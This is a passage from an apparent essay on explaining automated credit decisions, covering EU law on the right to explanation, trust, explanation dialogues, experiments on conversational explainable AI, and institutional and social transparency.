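This GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, so it may not help an applicant if an officer looks at the score and really makes the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect. As the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk sets out in *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. A person who believes such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

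Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, notes that the Act treats systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The loan example would fall into this category if such a simple formula counts as an AI system.

It is less clear whether applicants can use the right yet. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions in the amended timetable, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*. But the July 2026 amendments postponed other provisions on which Article 86 seems to depend. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for classifying systems like credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Applicants have had the right on paper since August, but a lender could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until then.

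The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, doesn't resolve this in its explanation of the delay. The explanation cites late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and mentions only the postponed provisions. Courts may have to settle the matter. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two cases about Article 86 before the Court of Justice in May, but thought neither could succeed on that basis yet.

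The GDPR may change too. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering separate amendments to it. A lender that already explains its decisions to the standard set in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has less reason to worry about any of these dates.

### Informing people or raising their trust

A lender can follow the law and still choose which facts to disclose mainly to make itself look good. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust enforcement from trust empowerment. Trust enforcement is Dwyer's term for presenting selected information to produce trust. Lewis and Marsh had observed that discussions of "trusting AI" often move in this direction, from inviting people to trust it to making them do so. Trust empowerment means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide how much to trust.

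In their meta-analysis, Atf and Lewis count both trust that people reached for themselves and trust that somebody engineered, so the correlation they found between explainability and trust may combine the two.

"All the relevant information" can't mean everything the lender knows. Data Protection Report describes research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on explaining AI's role in credit decisions, in which people who received more detail about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average. A good explanation has to be selective, so the difference between empowerment and enforcement must lie in why the explainer chose what to include.

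Suppose nine in ten of the lender's applicants are employees and the rest are self-employed, and its formula is right about 95% of employees but only 55% of self-employed people. Overall, it is right 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55 = 91% of the time. A lender that quotes only the 91% to a self-employed applicant tells the truth but leaves out the 55%, which matters most to that person. A useful check is whether the lender would have included the same kind of fact if it had made the lender look worse.

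Presentation can also raise trust. In *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, Alpsancar and Klenk (2026) consider social explainable AI, in which a system adapts its explanations to the user as they interact. Explanations can protect people from manipulation by AI, but Alpsancar and Klenk argue that they also carry risks. An interactive, humanlike system may seem more trustworthy whether or not its explanations are good. For example, a chatbot might sympathise with the refused applicant and answer every question politely, and the applicant might leave satisfied without learning that time in the job counts.

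Alpsancar and Klenk also see a benefit for skilful users, including people with "healthy distrust", who can use the system's adaptability to get an explanation relevant to them. A distrustful applicant might ask what else the lender considered, what they should avoid changing, which interest rate the target would get them and how long the offer will last. But this takes considerable skill, which conflicts with the promise that AI will save people effort. Applicants who don't know what to ask need the answers most, so the lender should provide them without being asked.

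### Rewriting the letter

The lender could replace "another £5,000 of income would have been enough" with something like this:

> We refused your application because you scored 9 and we lend to people who score 10 or more. You get 2 points for every £10,000 of income and 1 point for every year in your current job. We recorded your income as £30,000 and your time in the job as 3 years, and we used no other facts. You would qualify for a loan at 12% interest if you stayed one more year in your current job on the same pay, got a rise to £32,500 by the time you had been there for three and a half years, got a rise to £35,000 from your current employer now, or moved to a new job that pays at least £50,000. If you change jobs, your time in the job goes back to zero, so with a new job that pays less than £45,000 you would wait longer than if you stayed where you are. Our 6% loan requires a score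 of 13. We will apply these rules to any application you make in the next 18 months. If we have recorded something wrongly, or you think the decision is unfair, you can ask a member of staff to review it. Other lenders use different rules and may accept you now.

The last sentence may be the most useful one in the letter for an applicant who needs the money this month. The lender has a reason to leave it out, though, since it may send a customer to a competitor.

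## Conducting the explanation as a two-way exchange

Even the rewritten letter can leave an applicant with an unanswered question. Someone who reads that changing jobs resets their time in the job to zero may wonder whether a promotion within the same company counts as a change. They could hardly have asked this before reading the letter, so the lender's earlier research into applicants' questions may well have missed it. An officer could answer it quickly over the phone.

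### Why one message often fails

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, argue that everyday explanations often go this way. People often discover what they don't understand only while someone is explaining it, and the answer to one question may raise another. Rohlfing and colleagues therefore call the thing to be explained a "moving target". Much research on explainable AI instead assumes that the recipient lacks a particular piece of knowledge, which the explainer can identify beforehand and then supply.

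Personalising the message doesn't solve this problem. A lender may know an applicant's role, expertise and question before it writes, and still not know whether the applicant followed the second sentence. In an experiment by Clark and Krych, pairs of people who couldn't monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. Rohlfing and colleagues cite this result to support their view, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether findings about conversation in general hold for explanations.

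An exchange also helps the explainer judge how deep to go. Drivers need to know how to operate a car, but most don't need to know how the engine works. A shallow explanation sometimes works where a detailed one fails, and the explainer may not know which to give until the recipient reacts.

### The shape of an explanation dialogue

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018) set out in *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* to base a model of explanation on real conversations instead of theory. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from 20 transcripts. Of these, 145 came from US Supreme Court hearings, 118 from journalists' interviews, 85 from conversations between people and chatbots, and 50 from question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. The researchers labelled each piece of text, for example as a "why" question or a counter-argument, grouped the labels, and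 worked out which labels tended to follow which.

In the resulting model, a dialogue usually starts with a question, which may include background, a preconception or an alternative the questioner has in mind. The explainer gives an explanation, the recipient acknowledges it, and the explainer may acknowledge that in turn. Either can also ask what Madumal and colleagues call a return question, the explainer to clarify what the recipient wants to know and the recipient to follow up. A follow-up repeats the cycle, while a question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

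After receiving an explanation, the recipient can also challenge it. This starts a second loop, in which one party presents an argument and the other accepts or counters it. The conversation then ends or goes back to explaining. It can switch between the two loops several times, and some dialogues begin with an argument instead of a question.

A typical dialogue contained several questions, explanations and acknowledgements, so people rarely settled a matter in one round. They behaved differently with chatbots, almost never giving background when they asked a question. Madumal and colleagues suspect that people didn't expect a chatbot to use it. A lender's chatbot may therefore have to ask for details that applicants would volunteer to a loan officer.

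Explainers seldom asked clarifying questions. In all six types of dialogue the researchers compared, the most common number was zero. This is a poor guide for a loan officer, because the journalists and Supreme Court justices in these dialogues are practised at asking for what they need, unlike many refused applicants.

The model also has no step for finding out whether the explanation worked. The philosopher Douglas Walton's earlier model, developed from theory, includes an examination stage for this purpose. Madumal and colleagues didn't find such a stage in their transcripts, where most types of dialogue were most likely to end with an explanation. They expect that teaching sessions or oral exams would have looked different. The only sign of success in their model is that the recipient acknowledges the explanation, which people can do for reasons other than having understood it.

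### Building an understanding together

The missing check is central to Rohlfing and colleagues' account. They describe explaining as "co-construction", in which both parties work out together what needs explaining and build an understanding of it. The explainer does this partly by monitoring, or looking for evidence of what the recipient has understood so far, and partly by scaffolding, or giving temporary help that lets someone take a step they couldn't yet take alone. The term "scaffolding" comes from research on how adults help children with difficult tasks, giving more help when a child struggles and withdrawing it as the child improves.

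Rohlfing and colleagues express the process in symbols. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, let C[t] be what the recipient understands at time t, M(C[t]) the explainer's estimate of it, and G[t] what the explainer wants the recipient to understand at that point. The explainer then acts on

gap[t] = Δ(G[t], M(C[t]))

where Δ stands for some way of comparing the two. The gap depends on the explainer's estimate because nobody can observe another person's understanding directly. An officer who takes "I see" at face value will conclude that the estimate matches the goal and stop, even if the applicant has understood nothing. Monitoring makes the estimate more accurate, and scaffolding brings the recipient's understanding closer to the goal.

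The goal can change too, so G also has a time attached. An officer may set out to explain the formula, learn that the applicant mainly wants to know whether to accept a job offer, and agree to talk about that instead. The notation doesn't include a method for estimating understanding or measuring the gap, and Rohlfing and colleagues list both as open research questions.

They also describe explaining as a social practice, a routine with roles that people recognise before they begin. The linguist Morek divides the routine into five jobs: showing that a topic is relevant, agreeing on what needs explaining, explaining how things are connected, closing the explanation, and moving on to other talk. Miller's "transfer of knowledge" covers only the third job, which is also most of what a refusal letter does.

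Social roles can make it harder to check whether a recipient has understood an explanation. Recipients feel some pressure to show that they have, especially when the explainer has higher status. Howley and colleagues found that students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher. An applicant might likewise admit confusion to a chatbot but hide it from an officer.

A 30-chapter book, *Social Explainable AI* (2026), edited by Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, develops these ideas into a research programme. The book describes social interaction by three characteristics, which the report of the NII Shonan Meeting behind it sets out in more detail:

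- **Patternedness:** different contexts and goals give people different roles, which affect how they explain. For example, an applicant may treat a call about a refusal as an appeal, while the officer treats it as a request for information.
- **Incrementality:** each contribution builds on the one before, including the recipient's questions and signs of understanding.
- **Multimodality:** people explain through several channels, such as speech, pictures and gestures. An officer on the telephone can hear an applicant hesitate, which a chatbot that only receives typed text can't do.

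In the book's chapter on adaptation, Buhl, Wrede and colleagues (2026) treat monitoring and scaffolding as support that explainer and recipient give each other. For example, an applicant who says "I follow the part about income, but not the years" helps the officer monitor what the applicant has understood.

In Umeå University's *Umeå researchers take the lead in developing more understandable AI systems*, Främling gives a practical reason for the programme, which is that existing explanations mainly serve professionals, while people whose loan applications are rejected can't absorb the information. But making a system more interactive also has risks, and the book includes Alpsancar and Klenk's warning about manipulation.

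Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, reach a similar conclusion from feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they know and whose knowledge counts. They apply it to methods such as SHAP, which rank inputs by their influence on an output. They call for research on explanations to consider social context and adopt "more interactional ways of knowing", which give recipients a part in constructing explanations. For instance, a parent returning from leave knows why they have spent so little time in their job, but an attribution calculated from the lender's data could not include that reason.

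The officer and the applicant can decide together which comparison matters, how much detail to go into and what a fact means in the applicant's life, but not what produced the score. An officer who agreed to a more comfortable reason for the score would be giving an unfaithful explanation.

### The refusal, explained by telephone

Suppose the refused applicant phones the lender, which approved them for a loan four years ago. The table labels each move in the call, using Madumal and colleagues' terms where they have them.

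| What happens | Move |
|---|---|
| The applicant asks, "You lent to me four years ago on the same pay. Is this because I missed a payment last year?" | Question with background and a preconception |
| The officer replies, "No, the score doesn't use missed payments. Would you like to know what has changed since then, or how to get a loan now?" | Correction, then a clarifying return question |
| The applicant wants to know what has changed. | Agreement on what needs explaining |
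| The officer explains, "Each year in your job counts for one point. You had 6 years then and have 3 now, so your score fell from 12 to 9. We lend at 10." | Explanation |
| The applicant says, "Right, I see." | Acknowledgement |
| The officer asks, "Suppose you took a new job at £35,000. What would happen to your score?" | Monitoring |
| The applicant answers, "It would go up to 10." | Evidence of a misunderstanding |
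| The officer says, "You're right that the pay would add a point. But your years would start again from zero. What would that make the total?" | Scaffolding |
| The applicant works it out: "Seven. So I'd be worse off." | Evidence of understanding |
| The applicant objects, "But I only lost my last job because the company closed. Why should that count against me?" | Argument |
| The officer accepts the point: "The formula can't tell that from leaving by choice. I can ask a colleague to review your application with that in mind." | Argument accepted, and a change of topic from the score to a review |

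In Madumal and colleagues' model, the call could have ended successfully at "Right, I see". The applicant might then have taken the new job and applied again with a score of 7. The officer found the mistake by asking the applicant to apply the explanation to a new case, a test that is harder to bluff through than "Do you understand?"

The officer also confirmed the part of the answer that was right, supplied only the missing fact and left the addition to the applicant. Finally, the applicant told the lender something it didn't know, that the company had closed. The closure doesn't change the explanation of the score, but it may change what the lender should do about it.

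### Talking to the system without being checked

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether conversation helps people who use a system's advice. Their 306 online participants acted as loan officers. Each judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then after seeing the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the prediction. The other four could also use five types of explanation, including SHAP and counterfactuals, which the researchers had matched to questions from the XAI question bank. One of these four groups used a dashboard with the explanations under separate tabs. Another used a scripted chatbot that offered them through buttons and menus, and a third used a "steered" version of that chatbot, which also drew attention to the three facts that had mattered most to the participant's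 own decision. The fourth group typed questions to the language model GPT-4, which answered them using the same five methods.

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Steered chatbot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
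| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time taken | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

Every explanation interface made people follow the AI more, and the differences in accuracy weren't significant. All five groups were less accurate than someone who had accepted every prediction. The fourth row shows the clearest harm. Without explanations, participants who started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time when the AI disagreed. With the language model, they kept it only 11% of the time, significantly less often than with the dashboard. The AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, so each person's figure depends on very few decisions, but the difference between the groups is large.

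Participants who used either chatbot didn't rate their understanding significantly higher than those who used the dashboard. The researchers also compared the facts that participants considered most important with those that SHAP ranked as most influential in the AI's decisions. By this measure, the language-model group understood the system significantly less well than any other group with explanations.

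The results for trust were similarly modest. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who used the dashboard or either chatbot found the AI more understandable and predictable. They didn't rate it significantly higher on competence or general trust, and the chatbots did no better than the dashboard on any of these scales. He and colleagues write in their abstract that the conversational interface can produce better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their tests don't support this.

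They attribute the overreliance to an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works better than one does. Being able to explore explanations may produce this belief, and a language model's fluent answers may strengthen it. In support, they report that people who thought they understood the system better, found the explanations more useful or trusted the AI more also tended to overrely on it.

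This is plausible, but He and colleagues didn't measure the illusion directly. They could have asked participants to explain the system in their own words and then rate their understanding again. If the language model had inflated people's view of the AI, we might also expect those who used it to trust the AI most, yet their trust scores were slightly lower than those of the other groups with explanations. Tiredness may have contributed too, since these participants spent about an hour on ten decisions.

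### Telling a language model to check

None of these interfaces tested whether participants had understood. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* by instructing a language model to do so. They analysed conversations between 277 people and Llama 3.1, each about the board game Quarto, the human sleep cycle or the formation of black holes. They told the model only to act as an explainer in the basic version. In the enhanced version, they also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told it to use both.

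The instructions led the model to test people's prior knowledge more often and ask more checking questions. Participants sent an average of 9.3 messages instead of 8.2, and more often explained things back to the model. They also rated the model as more co-constructive, at 4.1 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

But participants didn't learn more on average from the enhanced version, even though it seemed much more attentive. They answered 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly with the enhanced version and 75.1% with the basic one. On questions that required them to apply what they had learned, they scored 69.5% and 67.0%. Neither difference was significant.

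With the enhanced version, more people did well on comprehension and more did badly, while fewer scored in the middle. People who gave more explanations of their own tended to understand more, although the correlation was weak (0.16). This fits earlier research showing that explaining something to yourself can improve understanding, but people who already understood the topic may have had more to say.

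The model seemed worse at scaffolding than at monitoring. Fichtel and colleagues compared how readable its explanations were in 14 conversations, before and after participants signalled that they hadn't understood. On one index of complexity, its language became about 15% simpler in explanations of sleep and 14% simpler in those of black holes, but 38% more complex in those of the board game. Fourteen conversations are very few, and simpler wording is only one form of help, since a confused player may be helped more by an example move.

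The topics also differ from AI decisions, because a refused applicant has money at stake and perhaps a grievance, and no textbook describes the lender's formula. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, which may scaffold better. Groß, Richter and Wrede (2025), in *SHIFT*, instead build the monitoring into the software. Their system for robots tracks where a person looks, how much more they can probably take in and how they did on earlier tasks, then uses this to select whether to pause or to add an instruction about what not to do. Their proof of concept examined how well the system adapted to four types of user, so it doesn't show whether people would understand more.

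### Adjusting the explanation to trust

A system can also monitor how much someone trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople each answered 30 school science questions, and doctors each made 30 diagnoses from written symptoms. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

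These ratings predicted whether doctors went on to accept the AI's diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then varied the explanations according to the level of trust. If trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. If trust was above 8, it gave a counter-explanation, with reasons why its answer might be wrong. Between these levels it gave only the answer and its confidence. The supporting reasons made people less likely to reject correct answers when trust was low, and the counter-explanations made them less likely to accept wrong ones when trust was high.

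Giving explanations every time was less effective and sometimes harmful. Doctors made less accurate decisions when they always saw explanations supporting the AI's advice than when they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations encounter many misleading ones and stop believing them.

Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but the approach also worked with a small language model answering the science questions. The figures below cover cases where participants initially disagreed with it.

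| | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct answers when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong answers when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In a separate experiment, a ten-second pause with no explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message claiming that the AI was "thinking" did little when trust was low. The AI was doing no extra reasoning, so the message was false, and a lender shouldn't copy it even if it had worked.

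A lender would find the method hard to use as it stands. Participants learned the right answer straight after each problem, but a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays. Officers would also have to keep reporting how much they trust the system, because estimates of trust based on participants' behaviour were unreliable. The best estimate had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust participants reported.

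High trust isn't always a mistake, either. An officer may have good reason to rate their trust in a sound formula 9 out of 10, and Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems should compare trust with how well the AI performs. A lender also couldn't withhold the reason for a refusal just because the applicant already trusts the lender, so adjusting an explanation to the applicant's trust can only add to what the applicant receives.

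### Is the idea wrong, or only the systems?

He and colleagues' results are evidence against the view that people will understand an AI system better if they can talk to it, but much weaker evidence against co-construction. The interfaces let people choose explanations and follow them up, as in Madumal and colleagues' loop, but didn't check whether they had understood. Even the steered chatbot only told participants how their reasons compared with the AI's.

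Fichtel and colleagues' results are harder to discount because their enhanced model did ask checking questions. The model may have failed to use the answers, as its uneven scaffolding suggests. Or checking may add little when people can learn a topic well enough from clear text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Supporters of the interactional view shouldn't blame every failure on poor monitoring, since no experiment could then count against them. A fairer test would give two groups of applicants the same facts from equally skilled officers, in calls of the same length. One group's officers would ask checking questions and respond to the answers, while the other's would repeat the facts. The applicants would then work out what a new job would do to their score. If checking made no difference to their accuracy, even with good human explainers, co-construction would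 have little to offer lenders.

Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments give the view some indirect support. Adapting to people improved their decisions when the system had a direct report of their trust, but trust is different from understanding, and people can make better decisions without understanding the system any better. For now, the evidence counts mainly against systems that converse without checking whether people understand. The case for checking still rests largely on how people talk to each other about things other than AI decisions.

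A lender has enough reason to train its officers to check applicants' understanding, since one question about a new job takes less than a minute and can prevent a costly mistake. It should be more cautious about giving applicants or officers a chatbot. If an applicant gets the checking question wrong twice, the chatbot should pass them to an officer. Loan officers should record their own view of each application before opening the chatbot, so that the lender can see how often they abandon a correct judgment after using it.

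## Explaining who stands behind the system

Even after an officer has explained a refusal clearly and checked that the applicant understands it, the applicant may still ask, "Who decided that this was a good way to choose?" The officer can't answer by describing the formula, and needs to give a social explanation of who built the system, who runs it, who checks it and who is responsible for its mistakes. The lender might say that its credit team built the formula from past loans, that an outside auditor tests it every year, and that the head of lending is responsible for it.

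### Why people board planes

Airline passengers trust a flight because they believe somebody licenses pilots, inspects aircraft and investigates crashes. This is institutional trust, which rests on the rules and bodies that govern an activity. Kroeger and colleagues point out that for centuries people had to rely on personal knowledge of someone when deciding, for example, who should operate on them. Patients now accept a certified surgeon they have never met.

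Kroeger and colleagues take their account of this trust from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, as do Knowles and Richards in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021). In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Giddens writes about trust in "abstract systems", such as medicine or aviation, which are too large for anyone to know personally. People meet these systems at access points, where a doctor or a flight attendant represents the system. How the representative behaves, which Giddens calls facework, affects how much people trust the whole system.

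For many applicants, the loan officer is the access point to credit scoring. In a later version of the theory, which Knowles and Richards adopt, facework builds institutional trust when representatives visibly rely on the system's rules and resources. An officer who says "I have to send disputed refusals to a reviewer, who can overturn them" tells the applicant something about how the lender works, while one who says "I'm sure the formula is fine" offers only personal reassurance.

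### Nobody can vet every system

Knowles and Richards argue that members of the public can't form well-founded trust in individual AI systems. In a common model of trust, a person judges whether something deserves trust, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Members of the public have trouble with all three steps. They can seldom judge a system or tell what the risks are, and they usually can't refuse to use it, so their distrust doesn't push companies to improve as it might if they could choose another system.

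Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can trust or distrust only "AI-as-an-institution". By this they mean the rules AI companies work under and the means of enforcing them, not the companies themselves. They use Giddens's three dimensions of an institution, which the table applies to credit scoring.

| Dimension | What it covers | What it would require of credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Signification | Shared meanings and symbols | Lenders and auditors agree on what "fair" means and what evidence would show it |
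| Legitimation | Norms, and sanctions for breaking them | Lenders that use discriminatory formulas face penalties that the public hears about |
| Domination | Power to make people comply | A regulator can inspect a formula and stop a lender from using it |

A weakness in any of the three can undermine trust. If every lender defines "fair" to suit itself, applicants learn nothing from a fairness badge. If nobody punishes offenders, people have less reason to follow the norms. And a regulator that can't understand a model can't regulate it effectively, even with the legal power to do so. Knowles and Richards think elected officials at the US Congress's Facebook hearings showed too little technical knowledge to inspire confidence in their laws.

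Auditors also need documents to inspect. Companies already document how they trained and tested their models, but in 2021 this was mostly voluntary and meant for their own staff or business customers. Knowles and Richards want standard documents that outside auditors can check, along with a growing record of past rulings on which systems were acceptable, like case law. They doubt that ordinary people could use such documents the way they use food labels. An applicant only needs to know that a qualified person can examine the formula and has the authority to act on what they find.

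Certification can be a reason for trust if it follows a genuine audit. Knowles and Richards think that trust is damaged when many companies certify themselves, and they advise certified companies to emphasise how rigorous the process was.

Knowles and Richards go further and suggest that explaining a system's inner workings to the public would erode trust, because it implies that individuals have to police AI themselves. They argue this from theory and don't test it. Their suggestion also concerns trust in AI generally, whereas a refused applicant needs reasons to object or reapply. They agree that people should be able to challenge AI, but think that documentation serves accountability better than a simplified account of the model. Even with a good auditor, an applicant with the wrong income on file would still need to see that income.

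### An experiment with online adverts

Kroeger and colleagues tested how social explanations affect trust. They began with four design sessions, in which 24 people with an average age of 24 discussed AI systems they knew, such as Alexa and facial recognition. Participants had ten minutes to write down anything they wanted explained, technical or not. They asked how well the systems worked and whether the explanations would be reliable and understandable. They also wanted to know what data the systems collected, how well it was protected, and which laws and organisations governed AI.

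The researchers used these themes to write explanations for roofing, project management and electronics adverts. They then recruited 350 people in the UK through an online platform. Most saw either three technical explanations or three from a set that mixed purely social explanations with ones that were both social and technical, and 40 did both parts.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical | Five percentages, such as "Relevance to offline activity is 30%", and a statement that the total score was high |
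| Social | "This ad generation AI has been certified by the Information Commissioner's Office." |
| Combined | "This ad is shown to you because you have searched for carpentry tools earlier", with a promise to keep the data for only 24 hours and use it for nothing else |

The Information Commissioner's Office is the UK's data protection regulator. Another social explanation was that the company valued privacy and wouldn't pass on people's data.

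After each advert, participants rated how much they agreed that they were confident in the system and that they liked using it for decision-making. Their trust score was the average of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5. The mean score across all explanations was 2.32, slightly below the midpoint.

The type of explanation had no significant overall effect on trust (p = 0.188), but its effect depended strongly on how participants rated their own digital skills (p < 0.001). Technical explanations produced the lowest trust of all among people who rated their skills "satisfactory" (the lowest category) and the highest among those who rated them "excellent". People who chose "good" trusted the system about equally regardless of explanation type. Trust after social and combined explanations was fairly similar across the three groups.

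The overall difference was so small partly because people reacted to technical explanations in opposite ways. A lender that tested its letters only on average applicants could conclude that the wording didn't matter and miss that it put off the people least comfortable with technology.

Adding the line about browsing history to a purely social explanation also seemed to increase trust, both for certification (p = 0.005) and for the privacy promise (p = 0.045). This is some evidence against Knowles and Richards's suggestion that technical information erodes trust. However, only one of the three adverts in each of these sets included the line, so the product advertised may account for some of the difference.

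The experiment leaves out two useful comparisons. Nobody saw an advert without an explanation, so the results show which explanation did better but not whether any of them raised trust. The experiment also didn't test the full list of percentages together with a social explanation, which might have suited the most skilled participants best.

The trust scale is also limited to two statements from a longer questionnaire. The researchers dropped most of the rest, including items on reliability and predictability, because the adverts weren't tailored to anyone. Few people use adverts to make decisions in the way the second statement implies, and liking a system isn't the same as being willing to depend on it. Measuring trust only by asking participants about it is common in this field, though. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026)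 reviewed 33 recent studies and found that 24 did so.

Participants' ratings of their own skills are another weakness. Only 17.7%, about 62 people, chose "satisfactory", and even they could use an online survey platform. Kroeger and colleagues suggest that the effects may be larger in the wider population. But self-ratings also reflect confidence, so some people who chose "excellent" may have liked the percentages because they looked scientific, much as the AI students in Ehsan and colleagues' robot study were impressed by unlabelled numbers. The technical explanations were also longer, which may have put some people off regardless of content.

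Finally, an irrelevant advert does the viewer almost no harm, whereas someone who has just been refused a loan may care much more about the formula, or much less about who certified it. Kroeger and colleagues suggest giving everyone the social information and letting people choose how much technical detail they see. The lender could sensibly start there, but should test the idea on its own letters.

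### A hospital model that nobody explained

Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe a case with much higher stakes in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. Their system, Sepsis Watch, warns staff at a Duke University hospital about patients who may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About one in five patients admitted there develop sepsis, and about one in ten of those die in hospital.

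A deep-learning model gives each patient a sepsis risk score every hour. A specialist nurse watches the scores and phones the emergency doctor about every high-risk patient, and the doctor decides whether to treat. The team made no deliberate effort to explain the scores. They saw less to gain from doing so because experts often disagree about who has sepsis, and hospitals are supposed to treat it in a standard way whatever its cause.

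They still had to win over the staff, who had bad memories of an earlier warning system. It produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. The team took several steps to make the new system trustworthy and to show that it was:

- They trained the model on the hospital's own records, compared it with other methods, and published the results.
- Clinicians specified the data that the model would use and reviewed patients' records to help set the threshold for high risk.
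- The team presented the model's failures as well as its successes at staff meetings.
- They registered a clinical trial in advance, set targets, and discussed switching the system off if it missed them.
- A safety board oversaw the system, and hospital leaders met every month to deal with concerns from staff.
- The developers stayed responsible for maintaining the system after its launch.

The safety board was less independent than it could have been. Sendak and colleagues call it external, but its members included the chief nursing officer, who apparently worked for the hospital.

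Staff also received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based partly on prescription drug labels. It named the developers, summarised the test results, and stated that the model couldn't explain its scores. It warned against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, and told staff to stop using it if its performance deteriorated or clinicians raised concerns about how people were using it. A lender could write a similar page for its loan officers, covering which applicants the formula was tested on and when to ignore its result.

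Staff who used the system still had to give explanations. Only about 20% of the patients above the risk threshold turned out to have sepsis, so a doctor who received a call had good reason to ask questions. Nurses began reading each patient's record before phoning so that they could answer, although the team hadn't told them to. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions needed explanations but the model's outputs didn't.

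They based their account on 27 interviews, more than 30 hours of observation and their own experience. Because they built the system, they had an interest in its success, and according to the Model Facts sheet, a company had licensed the model. They didn't compare the system with a version that explained its scores, and the clinical trial was still under way. Their account shows that professionals can work with an unexplained model when they have other evidence about it, but it doesn't show that leaving out explanations is better.

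It also applies more to the loan officer than to the applicant. Doctors can examine the patient and soon learn whether a warning was right. Sendak and colleagues suspect that staff trusted the model too much at first, and report that staff adjusted with experience. Most applicants will see only one or two decisions, too few to adjust in the same way.

### What colleagues did with the same advice

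A user may care less about who certified a system than about what happened when a colleague followed its advice. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) use the term "social transparency" for showing who did what with the system's earlier recommendations, when, and why. According to *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), an organisation can provide this information even when the model is a black box. For example, a loan officer looking at a score of 9 might see that a senior colleague approved a similar applicant last March because that applicant's previous employer had closed, and that the borrower has paid on time since.

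To explore the idea, Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 people who used or worked on AI systems, eight of them salespeople. Each played a seller setting a price for some software. An AI recommended $100 and listed the factors behind that price. After choosing a price, participants saw how three colleagues had handled earlier recommendations. One was a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer.

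After seeing the records, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence in the decision rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. Some participants said they had become more confident in themselves but less confident in the AI. Social information can therefore reduce trust in a system as well as increase it, which makes it useful for deciding when to overrule the system's advice.

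The study can't show whether the new prices were better, because the sale was imaginary and had no correct price, and no comparison group reconsidered its prices without the records. The prices also became less spread out, with their standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. Participants may have converged because they had all learned something relevant, or because they were copying a director. Several raised the danger of groupthink. Others worried that employers could use the records to monitor staff, or doubted that busy colleagues would bother to write comments.

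Participants rated what happened as the most important information, closely followed by why it happened. Who was involved and when it happened ranked much lower. The lender could so leave out its officers' names and show only their roles, which would protect their privacy and might make junior staff less likely to defer to a particular person. It should also include cases where overruling the formula turned out badly, or officers will learn only from the successes.

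### When the claim is empty

The main objection to social explanations applies to Kroeger and colleagues' experiment. They varied what people were told, not how trustworthy the system was. Everyone could see the same adverts, whatever they had searched for, so the explanations didn't describe a working system. A company with a terrible system could print the same line about certification and presumably win the same trust without deserving it.

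The carbon-footprint platform in Vienna, which Cech and Wagner (2019) studied in *eRollin’ On Green*, raises a similar worry. Residents who trusted it because researchers had made it were right about its origins and had reason to think the researchers weren't trying to sell them anything, but its calculations could still have been inaccurate. According to Atf and Lewis, residents also gave little weight to the tool's accountability, so they might not have asked who would correct a mistake. A company could exploit this trust in researchers by putting a university's logo on its product.

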